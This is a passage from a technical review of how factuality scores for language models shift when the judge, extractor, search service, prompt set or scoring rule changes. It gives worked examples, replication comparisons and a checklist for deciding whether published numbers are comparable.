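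**Many upgrades make no clear difference.** Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges on four datasets, three of which asked which of two answers was better. The only reliable gain came from moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 4-billion-parameter one. It appeared on two of the four datasets, and on one of them accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. Moving between successive MiniMax releases produced no reliable gain. A user whose present judge is still available may gain nothing by upgrading.

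These studies also tested score conversions, with mixed results. Sunkavalli used 100 human-graded essays to estimate each judge's average error and subtract it. This removed almost all of the spurious 133-point drop, but reduced the typical error on a single essay only from 191 points to 160. With 10 human-graded essays, the typical error was 167. Fitting a line instead of subtracting a constant reduced it to 154, which was not a clear improvement at this sample size.

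Zhang and Yang had less success. For each of two model families, they fitted a line to 24 proposals, but neither line predicted the average shift on the remaining proposals. Gemma's line failed because the new version gave weak proposals lower scores than the old version did and strong proposals higher scores, so no single correction could fit both. An updated factuality judge might similarly score weak subject models lower and strong ones higher.

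### Preparing for a replacement

The most useful preparation is to score an anchor set while the old component still works. An anchor set is a stored set of texts that the user scores again whenever part of the evaluator changes. It should contain ordinary texts from several subject models, with both low and high scores. Specially constructed examples can give a misleading estimate of the shift. Zhang and Yang selected or wrote half of their anchors to be clearly good or clearly flawed. Gemma's shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the full anchor set but only 0.11 on ordinary proposals.

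The number of texts depends on the smallest shift that matters. If the difference between old and new scores has a standard deviation of d points from one text to another, detecting an average shift of t points 80% of the time takes roughly

8 × (d/t)²

texts. With d = 12, a 6-point shift takes about 32 texts and a 3-point shift about 130. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably, while the 19-point one took about 100.

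Each run should leave behind everything needed to repeat its later steps:

- the subject model's texts, with the prompts and settings that produced them
- the extracted claims, each linked to its source sentence
- the search queries, their dates, and the exact passages that the judge read
- the judge's complete replies as well as the labels taken from them
- the dated model names, the full text of every prompt, and the scoring code

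Saving complete replies matters because a new model may phrase its answers in a way that the old code can't read. Yang and colleagues had two judges debate each answer, and some of the changes in accuracy were very large. Their program recorded a default verdict whenever it couldn't read a reply, and it didn't save the replies, so they can't tell how much of the change came from the debate and how much from the default.

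For an open model, the user should also keep a copy of the weights and note the exact revision.

### Changing one component at a time

With the anchor set ready, a replacement takes six steps:

1. Score the anchor set twice with the old configuration, to measure its ordinary noise.
2. Give the new judge the saved claims and the saved evidence, so that only the judge differs.
3. If the extractor is also changing, run the new one on the saved texts and compare the claims by the checks in the section on extractors. Search for evidence for the new claims, then judge them with the old judge as well as the new one.
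4. Compare both judges with human labels on a few hundred claims.
5. Compare the shift for each subject model separately.
6. Decide whether to convert the old scores, rescore the old texts or start a new series.

Step 4 is essential because a score may fall simply because the new judge is better. The invented example below has 400 human-labelled claims, half of them true.

| Judge | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct labels | Score for a text with true precision 0.60 |
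|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 180 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 85% | 0.62 |
| New | 160 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 87.5% | 0.50 |

The new judge makes fewer mistakes and separates subject models slightly better, since s − f rises from 0.70 to 0.75. It also lowers the score by 12 points, so anyone who chose the judge whose scores best matched earlier ones would keep the less accurate judge.

Zhang and Yang propose sorting replacements by the kind of damage they do, and their scheme adapts well to claims.

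| Result on the anchor set | What to do |
|---|---|
| The new judge accepts true and false claims at similar rates | Revise the prompt or choose another judge |
| Subject models shift by clearly different amounts | Rescore all the stored texts, or start a new series if they are lost |
| All subject models shift together or lie close to a line | Continue with the new judge, and convert only those old scores whose texts are lost |

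The order matters because converting a judge's scores is useless if the judge can't tell true claims from false ones. Zhang and Yang's version needs about 200 judge calls and uses fixed thresholds. They chose these thresholds after seeing some of their data and have since tested them on only two more pairs of models, so the general approach has more support than the exact numbers.

Publishing old and new scores side by side for at least one round lets readers see how much the replacement changed the results. If a chart joins the two series with one continuous line, readers may mistake a change of judge for a change in the subject model.

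### Changing the search service

A new search service needs the test described in the section on evidence sources, with the saved claims and the judge unchanged. Both services should receive the same queries on the same day, because even a single service's results change over time. If the old results are six months older than the new ones, the difference in scores reflects both the change of service and six months of changes to the web.

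Google and Bing returned mostly different links in the study by Grossman and colleagues, so switching between them is close to choosing a new source of evidence. Replacing Serper with another reseller of Google results should matter much less if the location, language and device settings stay the same. The new reseller may still return a different number of results or cut snippets at a different length, and both affect what the judge reads. An evaluator that uses a reseller also depends on both the reseller and Google, and either can change the results.

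Comparing the lists of links is a quick first test, but the scores depend on the labels. For each subject model, the user counts the claims labeled as supported only with the old service and those labeled as supported only with the new one. If the difference between these counts, as a share of all claims, is about the same for every subject model, comparisons between the models will still hold even though their scores shift.

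### What stored evidence can and can't do

Stored evidence is most valuable after the old judge is retired. In the invented example below, a user scored an anchor set in January and saved the search results, and the provider later retired the judge. In November the user scored the same set twice with a new judge, first using the January search results and then using fresh ones.

| | January evidence | November evidence |
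|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 62 | No longer possible |
| New judge | 50 | 55 |

The overall change from January to November is −7 points. The first column shows that the new judge accounts for −12, and the second row shows that newer evidence accounts for +5, perhaps because web pages now cover more of the claims. A user who had not saved the January results would see only the −7 and could easily take it for a small change of judge. (The old judge might have gained more or less than 5 points from the newer evidence, but nobody can find out any more.)

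Stored results also make it cheap to try several candidate judges, since the searches don't have to be paid for again. Saving only the links is not enough, because pages change and disappear.

The store holds results only for searches that have already been run. A new subject model makes claims that nobody has searched for, and a new extractor words old claims differently, so both need fresh searches, as does a judge that can request a second search. If a user compares an old model's stored results with a new model's fresh ones, only the new model benefits from pages published since the old search. For a fair comparison, the program should search again for both models' claims within the same few days, or check both against one dated collection.

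Stored evidence goes out of date, even when the store is complete. A score based on evidence collected in January still correctly records what the judge could confirm then, but each month it becomes a poorer guide to what a reader could confirm today. A practical approach is to keep the January evidence permanently for testing new judges and to run fresh searches on the anchor set once or twice a year. If the same judge's score on the fresh evidence differs from its score on the stored evidence, the evidence has changed, and the user should search again before comparing an old subject model with a new one.

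## Comparing published numbers across papers and years

Each research group chose its own evaluator and often its own prompts, so two papers can report different numbers under the same label for reasons unrelated to the subject models. A user who replaces a judge can compare the old and new versions by running both, but someone reading two papers usually can't.

### One model with two scores

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used the method that earlier sections call FactGRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write more accurate answers. Before training, the model's VeriScore precision on biographies was 25.9%. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced the method, they measured the same model before training at 35.8%.

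| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chen and colleagues | Amatya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies: precision | 25.9% | 35.8% |
| Biographies: supported claims per text | 10.3 | 12.1 |
| Alpaca-Fact: precision | 60.2% | 61.9% |
| Alpaca-Fact: supported claims per text | 30.7 | 20.0 |

The 9.9-point gap on biographies is unlikely to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues used 183 prompts, and Amatya and colleagues used about 490. Even if precision varied from text to text as much as mathematically possible, the standard error of the gap would be only 3.9 points.

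Two other differences don't explain why Amatya and colleagues report the higher figure. Their method gives a text without claims a precision of zero, which can only lower the figure. They also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, but the biographies averaged about 14 sentences, so the limit can't have cut many of them short.

That leaves at least four differences:

- **The people.** The 183 names are the ones whose biographies Min and colleagues had annotated by hand. The longer list probably comes from the 500 names they used for automatic scoring.
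- **The extractor and judge.** Chen and colleagues used VeriScore's small trained models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Amatya and colleagues leave the details of their scoring configuration to their code repository.
- **The search date.** Web results in 2025 and 2026 need not contain the same evidence.
- **The answers.** Amatya and colleagues generated theirs at temperature zero. Other settings would produce different biographies from the same model.

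Min and colleagues' scores give some idea of how much the choice of names matters. With ChatGPT as the judge, InstructGPT scored 47.6 on the short list of names and 52.8 on the long one, while ChatGPT scored 65.1 and 71.6. With Inst-LLaMA and the word check, the scores rose by only 0.6 and 1.7 points. The longer list may therefore be somewhat easier, but probably not by 10 points.

The two Alpaca-Fact prompt sets come from the same source and are nearly the same size (241 and 253 prompts). The precisions almost match, but Amatya and colleagues found a third fewer supported claims. Shorter answers or a coarser extractor could cause that, but neither would explain why the biographies had more supported claims in the later study. A more lenient judge should have raised precision on both kinds of text. Several differences probably acted together, and the two papers don't give enough information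 to separate their effects.

The apparent benefit of training depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Chen and colleagues report 47.1% for their trained model, a gain of 21.2 points over their own baseline. The gain would be 11.3 points over the other paper's baseline.

### A reproduction that kept the order

FLAME, another of the five training methods, changes both stages of ordinary training, which are fine-tuning on example answers and then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. Amatya and colleagues retrained all four Llama 2 70B variants compared in the original paper and measured their FActScores on 183 biographies.

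| Variant | Published | Reproduced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.7 | 53.9 | +9.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and preference training | 42.3 | 51.6 | +9.3 |
| Factuality-aware fine-tuning | 49.5 | 54.6 | +5.1 |
| Both stages factuality-aware (FLAME) | 47.9 | 54.2 | +6.3 |

Every score rose by 5 to 9 points in the replication, but the order of the four variants stayed the same. The gaps between them shrank, with FLAME's lead over the ordinary two-stage pipeline falling from 5.6 points to 2.6. The replication tested the whole experiment, not just the evaluator, because the team had to rebuild the training data and replace reward models that the original researchers had not released.

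Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce FLAME's other main claim, that the method does not reduce helpfulness. A language model judge preferred FLAME's answers to the ordinary pipeline's 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%. But the original judge, gpt-4-1106-preview, was no longer available, and they say they can't isolate the cause of the difference with one training run and a newer judge.

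### What a metric's name leaves open

A name such as VeriScore refers to a procedure that researchers can run with different models. Huang and Chen, for instance, followed SAFE's procedure with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, ran VeriScore with GPT-5. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, ran FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact with GPT-5.4 to compare human and machine summaries.

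Other groups give their variants new names. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an evaluator called VERIFY and a set of difficult prompts from real conversations. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with SAFE's extractor, then uses three language models to find and repair incomplete claims. Human annotators judged 12.7% of 451 claims from SAFE's extractor to be incomplete, about half of those because a necessary condition was missing.

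| Paper and year | Evaluator and score | Extractor | Judge | Evidence source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2024 | VERIFY: precision | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | Google, five rounds of queries |
| Lage and Ostermann, 2025 | FActScore: precision | Olmo | Gemma | Wikipedia copy |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | VeriScore: precision and supported claims | Trained Mistral 7B | Trained Llama 3 8B | Google |
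| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | VERIFACT: precision and recall | SAFE's, with repairs by language models | Llama 3.3 70B | Google, with stored pages |
| Luo and colleagues, 2026 | VeriScore: F1@K | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Web search |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | VeriScore: sentence labels | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.1 | Same as extractor | Google |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | VeriScore: average support | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | Five Google results and the source document |
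| Saeed and Razniewski, 2026 | Own evaluator: supported, refuted and undecided shares | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-nano | Wikipedia or 133 websites |

Four of the eight rows are labelled VeriScore, but each reports a different measurement. In the summarisation study, the judge rates each claim from 0 to 1, and the score is the average rating. If every claim in a text were rated 0.6, the score would be 0.60, whereas accepting every claim rated above 0.5 would give a precision of 1.00.

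The source document in the same row also matters. When Liu and colleagues (the summarisation team) turned off web search and checked claims only against the document being summarised, human summaries still scored about 6 points higher than the average model on four datasets. On the fifth, where people had explained research papers to a general audience, human summaries scored 5 points lower than the average model. The writers had added correct background that was absent from the papers, and their score recovered when web search was turned back on. Under the full configuration, human summaries led with all four evaluators. That is more convincing than a lead with one, but all four ran on GPT-5.4 and could share its mistakes.

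Papers can calculate precision with different denominators. Saeed and Razniewski exclude undecided claims from the denominator. They also ask the extractor for at most ten claims per article, so their score reflects only a sample of each article's claims.

One paper stresses that Wikipedia supported 68.4% of GPT-5-mini's claims, more than 21 points below the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. That comparison depends on the scoring rule. The paper acknowledges that the gap consists mostly of undecided claims, and without them the factuality score would be about 98%, higher than the MMLU result. MMLU has no undecided category because every question has an answer key, whereas a claim in an encyclopedia article may have no evidence for or against it.

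Fatahi Bayat and colleagues show how much the same models' scores can differ between evaluators. All figures below are factual precision on FactBench's hardest prompts.

| Subject model | FActScore | SAFE | VERIFY | Factcheck-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.1 | 67.4 | 75.7 | 87.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.5 | 64.7 | 73.8 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.3 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 64.8 | 68.6 | 83.8 |

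GPT-4o's score ranges over 30 points across evaluators, while the four subject models stay within about 7 points of each other under any one evaluator. Gemini ranks last with FActScore and SAFE but second with Factcheck-GPT and VERIFY. Factcheck-GPT gives the highest scores partly because it uses the judge's own knowledge when a search finds nothing, whereas VERIFY labels such claims undecided and counts them against the text.

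A model's writing style also affects its rank. Under VERIFY, Llama 3.1 405B had the smallest share of unsupported claims but the largest share of undecided ones. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute the undecided claims to words such as "solid" and "well-known", which search results can't confirm or refute. A reader who saw only the last row of the VERIFY column might conclude that the largest model makes up the most claims.

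### Scoring rules

The scoring rules can change a published score as much as the models can. VeriScore sets the K in F1@K to the median number of claims for a group of subject models. Amatya and colleagues recalculated F1@K for one fixed set of biographies, taking each K from a different group.

| K | Models that determined K | Untrained model | FactGRPO | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Twelve, five of them versions of FAITH | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.164 |
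| 14 | Ten | 0.398 | 0.430 | 0.068 |
| 20 | Nine | 0.371 | 0.399 | 0.049 |
| 23 | Six | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.043 |
| 29 | One | 0.331 | 0.347 | 0.034 |

The untrained model scores 11 points lower in the last row than in the first, even though its biographies are the same. K is so low in the first row because five versions of FAITH, which usually answers in a few words, lowered the median.

The models rank in the same order on biographies at every K, and FactGRPO's lead over the untrained model stays between 1.6 and 3.2 points. Statistical significance is more sensitive to the choice of K. In the main comparison, FactGRPO had a small but statistically significant gain in F1@20 after the team filtered out irrelevant claims, but the gain was no longer significant at K = 23.

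Converting a published F1@K to another K requires the total and supported claim counts for every text, not just their averages. The untrained model's biographies in the main comparison averaged 27.6 claims, 12.0 of them supported. Putting those averages into the formula with K at 20 gives 0.50, but the published score is 0.37. Some biographies have almost no supported claims and score near zero, while those with more than 20 get no extra credit for recall.

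Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting precision and the number of supported claims separately, and call K "semi-arbitrary". Liu and colleagues, in the VERIFACT paper, object that using one K for all prompts sets the same target for simple questions as for complicated ones. They instead compile a list of reference facts for each prompt and measure how many of them an answer contains. This is closer to recall in the ordinary sense, but the difficulty then lies in choosing the reference facts.

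The treatment of texts without claims matters most for models that give very short answers. On Alpaca-Fact, FAITH has a precision of 0.101 if such texts count as zero and 0.781 if they are left out. Their ratio implies that only about 13% of FAITH's answers contained any claim. FAITH ranks far behind every other model when these texts count as zero, but would probably rank first if they were left out.

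Refusals cause a similar problem. In the reproduction, training with KnowRL, another of the five methods, reduced the number of correct answers on SimpleQA, a test with short answers, from nine to two out of 500 questions. Measured accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because the formula leaves out refused questions and refusals had risen from 10% to 93%.

Relevance filters also change models' scores and ranking. When Amatya and colleagues discarded claims that did not address the prompt, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact for the models that write full answers. FactGRPO had the highest precision on Alpaca-Fact before the filter, at 0.624. Afterwards its precision was 0.471, level with KnowRL and below the other three, though the gaps between these models and the untrained one were not statistically significant. The true drops are probably smaller,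 because human annotators agreed with 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

Unlike VeriScore, SAFE checks whether claims are relevant, so their scores differ even when both run on the same language model. Chen and colleagues saw during development that a model can fill its answers with correct but irrelevant facts. Asked who Leon Wildes was, their model said that he was an immigration attorney and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. When they rewarded only precision and the number of supported claims, precision reached 74.5%, the highest of any version they tested, but GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers to the untrained model's only 36.9% of the time.

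### Prompt sets with the same name

A language model writes the LongFact prompts, so running the code again can produce a new set. Amatya and colleagues used a set from 2026, while the published FactAlign scores used one from 2024. They report that the new prompts shifted absolute scores by about 19 points on identical model weights. For comparison, the released FactAlign model scored 2.7 points higher than the original model on the new set.

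Scores can differ by nearly as much between subsets of the same benchmark. With VERIFY, GPT-4o scores 75.7% on FactBench's hard prompts, 80.7% on the moderate ones and 91.6% on the easy ones. If a paper reports a FactBench score without naming the subset, the choice of subset alone could change the score by about 16 points.

Papers also often differ slightly in which prompts they select. The sets of 241 and 253 Alpaca-Fact prompts mentioned above both come from a larger set of 805 instructions, and the second team reran the FLAME paper's classifier to pick out the fact-seeking ones. Publishing the list of prompts would make such differences visible.

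### Leaderboards and system cards

A public leaderboard puts every model in one table, but the entries may span several years and several versions of the evaluator. Readers need to know which extractor, judge and search service the leaderboard uses, whether any of them changed after the first entries, and whether the maintainers then rescored the old entries. If the maintainers don't report this, comparing entries from different dates requires as much caution as comparing numbers from different papers.

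A benchmark can change even when the evaluator doesn't. The plan for FactBench is to add models as they appear and to update the prompts as more conversations become available. A score on the 2024 prompts and a score on a later edition would then come from different tests, even though both would be called FactBench scores.

The choice of prompts may also favour newer models. The hard set consists of user prompts to which strong models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, gave the answers with the most unsupported and undecided claims. A later model with the same overall error rate as those models would make some of its mistakes on other prompts, so it would probably score higher on this set than they do.

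FactRBench, the benchmark that accompanies VERIFACT, stores the complete web pages that its searches returned, so that later users can check claims against the same evidence. The developers collected the pages for 649 of its 1,096 prompts while checking answers from leading language models. A newer model may make true claims that no stored page covers, and these would lower its measured precision.

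The reference facts for those prompts come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B. Each of these models has an advantage in recall because the reference facts include some from its own answers. Liu and colleagues found that closed models tended to have higher recall than open ones. Three of the four reference models are closed, which may explain part of the result. The other 447 prompts avoid this problem because they use human-written answers from Reddit as references.

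In a system card, a developer describes the tests it ran on a new model. The developer also chooses the evaluator, and may use a newer one for each release. The ElementCheck results in the previous section imply that changing the evaluator could lower a score from about 70% to 48%, so an undisclosed change between two cards could hide a real improvement or make a new model look better when it isn't.

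When an older model appears in two model cards or two editions of a leaderboard, readers can compare its two scores. If its weights and settings are the same but its score has moved by more than the usual noise, the prompts or the evaluator changed. If the scores match to the last decimal place, the publisher probably copied the old one, because a fresh run with live search would rarely reproduce it exactly. The new model's score then comes from a different run than the older model's, and perhaps from a different configuration.

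### Deciding whether two numbers are comparable

The following steps lead to one of three outcomes: the numbers are comparable as levels, comparable only as differences or ranks, or not comparable.

1. Check that both numbers measure the same quantity, with the same treatment of irrelevant claims, undecided claims, refusals and texts without claims. For F1@K, K must match as well. If they differ, recalculate one of them from the counts for each text. If that isn't possible, the numbers are not comparable.
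2. Check the prompts and the evaluator configuration. If both are identical and any live searches took place within a few days of each other, the numbers are comparable as levels. The margin of error still applies, and it is wider than in a paired comparison unless the scores for each prompt are available.
3. If the prompts or the configuration differ, look for subject models that both publications scored without changing them. Compare each new model with the shared model in its own paper. The numbers are then comparable only as differences or ranks.
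4. Without a shared subject model, the numbers are not comparable. If the texts are public, score them again under one configuration.

Most pairs that pass step 2 come from a single table. For example, Chen and colleagues report a precision on biographies of 39.8% for DeepSeek V3 and 31.8% for DeepSeek R1. A reader can take the 8-point gap at face value, apart from the judge errors and sampling noise that affect any such comparison.

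Step 3 needs some judgement about the size of the gap. A different evaluator can widen or narrow a gap, as it did for FLAME, and can reverse a small one. For example, Llama 3.1 70B leads Gemini 1.5 Pro by 1.8 points with FActScore but trails it by 3.7 with VERIFY. As a rough rule, a lead of less than 5 points under one evaluator is weak evidence of a lead under another.

Several shared models are much better than one because they show how well the two evaluators agree. A high correlation alone is not enough, as the rebuilt FActScore showed. Rajendhran and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between VeriFastScore and VeriScore on twelve models, but these also covered a wide range, from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

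**Chen and colleagues' method and its reproduction.** The original paper reports a rise in biography precision from 25.9% to 47.1%, and the reproduction reports a rise from 35.8% to 36.9%. The pair passes step 1 because both report precision, though there is some doubt about how texts without claims were handled. It fails step 2 because the biographies are of different people and the evaluators probably differ too. Both papers include a score for the untrained Llama model, so under step 3 we can compare the gains of 21.2 and 1.1 points.

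The evaluators are unlikely to account for most of that difference. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the judge's s − f, so the second judge's s − f would have to be about a twentieth of the first's to shrink 21.2 points to 1.1. Scores from such a judge would hardly differ between any models, but the later study's configuration showed a significant 7-point drop in precision for KnowRL.

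Differences in training are the more likely reason. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 steps instead of about 3,700 and trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. They say their result applies to a tenth of the training budget, not to the method as published. The large gain therefore remains unconfirmed, though it has not been refuted.

Luo and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with a VeriScore reward, as a baseline for their own method, and its F1 on biographies rose 6.8 points, from 48.2 to 55.0. This supports the direction of the original result. The size of the gain can't be usefully compared with the other two, because it is measured in F1 rather than precision and their starting model had already received extra training to make it reason before answering.

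**A small model seems to beat a very large one.** On the Factory benchmark, Luo and colleagues report a score of 64.4 for Qwen3-4B, and Chen and colleagues report 22.3 for DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, well over a hundred times as many as Qwen3-4B. Taken at face value, the scores mean the small model is far more accurate.

The two numbers fail step 1 because the first is an F1 score and the second is precision. The other steps would also raise doubts. Chen and colleagues used a subset called Factory-Hard, while Luo and colleagues write only "Factory". One paper's judge was a small trained Llama model and the other's was GPT-5.

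The closest thing to a shared model is Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 22.2 in the first study and, after extra training, 54.2 in the second. These two versions of one model differ by 32 points, compared with 42 points between Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek V3. Most of the 42-point gap could therefore come from differences in how the two groups measured factuality. The scores are not comparable across the two studies, so they don't establish whether Qwen3-4B or DeepSeek V3 is better.

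### What a published score should state

A reader needs the following details to carry out those steps:

- **Subject model:** the exact version, temperature, length limit and system prompt. For a model that reasons before it answers, the publication should also state whether the evaluator scored only the final answer.
- **Prompts:** the dataset, its version or date of generation, the subset, the number of prompts and, if possible, the full list, with the reason for any exclusions.
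- **Extractor and judge:** the dated name of each model, the complete prompts and the exact version of the code. "VeriScore with GPT-5.4-2026-03-05" is much more useful than "VeriScore".
- **Evidence:** the search service or dated collection, the retrieval settings and the dates of the searches.
- **Scoring rule:** the claims that count in the denominator, the treatment of refusals and texts without claims, the value of K and how it was chosen, and whether the score averages texts or pools their claims.
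- **Counts:** the average numbers of supported and unsupported claims, the refusal rate and the share of texts without claims. A file with the counts for each text allows readers to apply a different K or a different rule.
- **Uncertainty:** the confidence interval, how it was calculated, and the results of any human audit.
- **Link to training:** whether the same evaluator, or a close relative, supplied the reward or the training labels. Chen and colleagues trained with Llama 3.3 70B as extractor and judge but evaluated with VeriScore's original models, partly to reduce the risk that their model had learned the quirks of one judge.
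- **Origin of the other numbers:** which scores in the table come from the same run and which come from earlier publications.
- **A shared reference:** the score of at least one unmodified open model in the same run, with its texts, so that a later paper can score it again.
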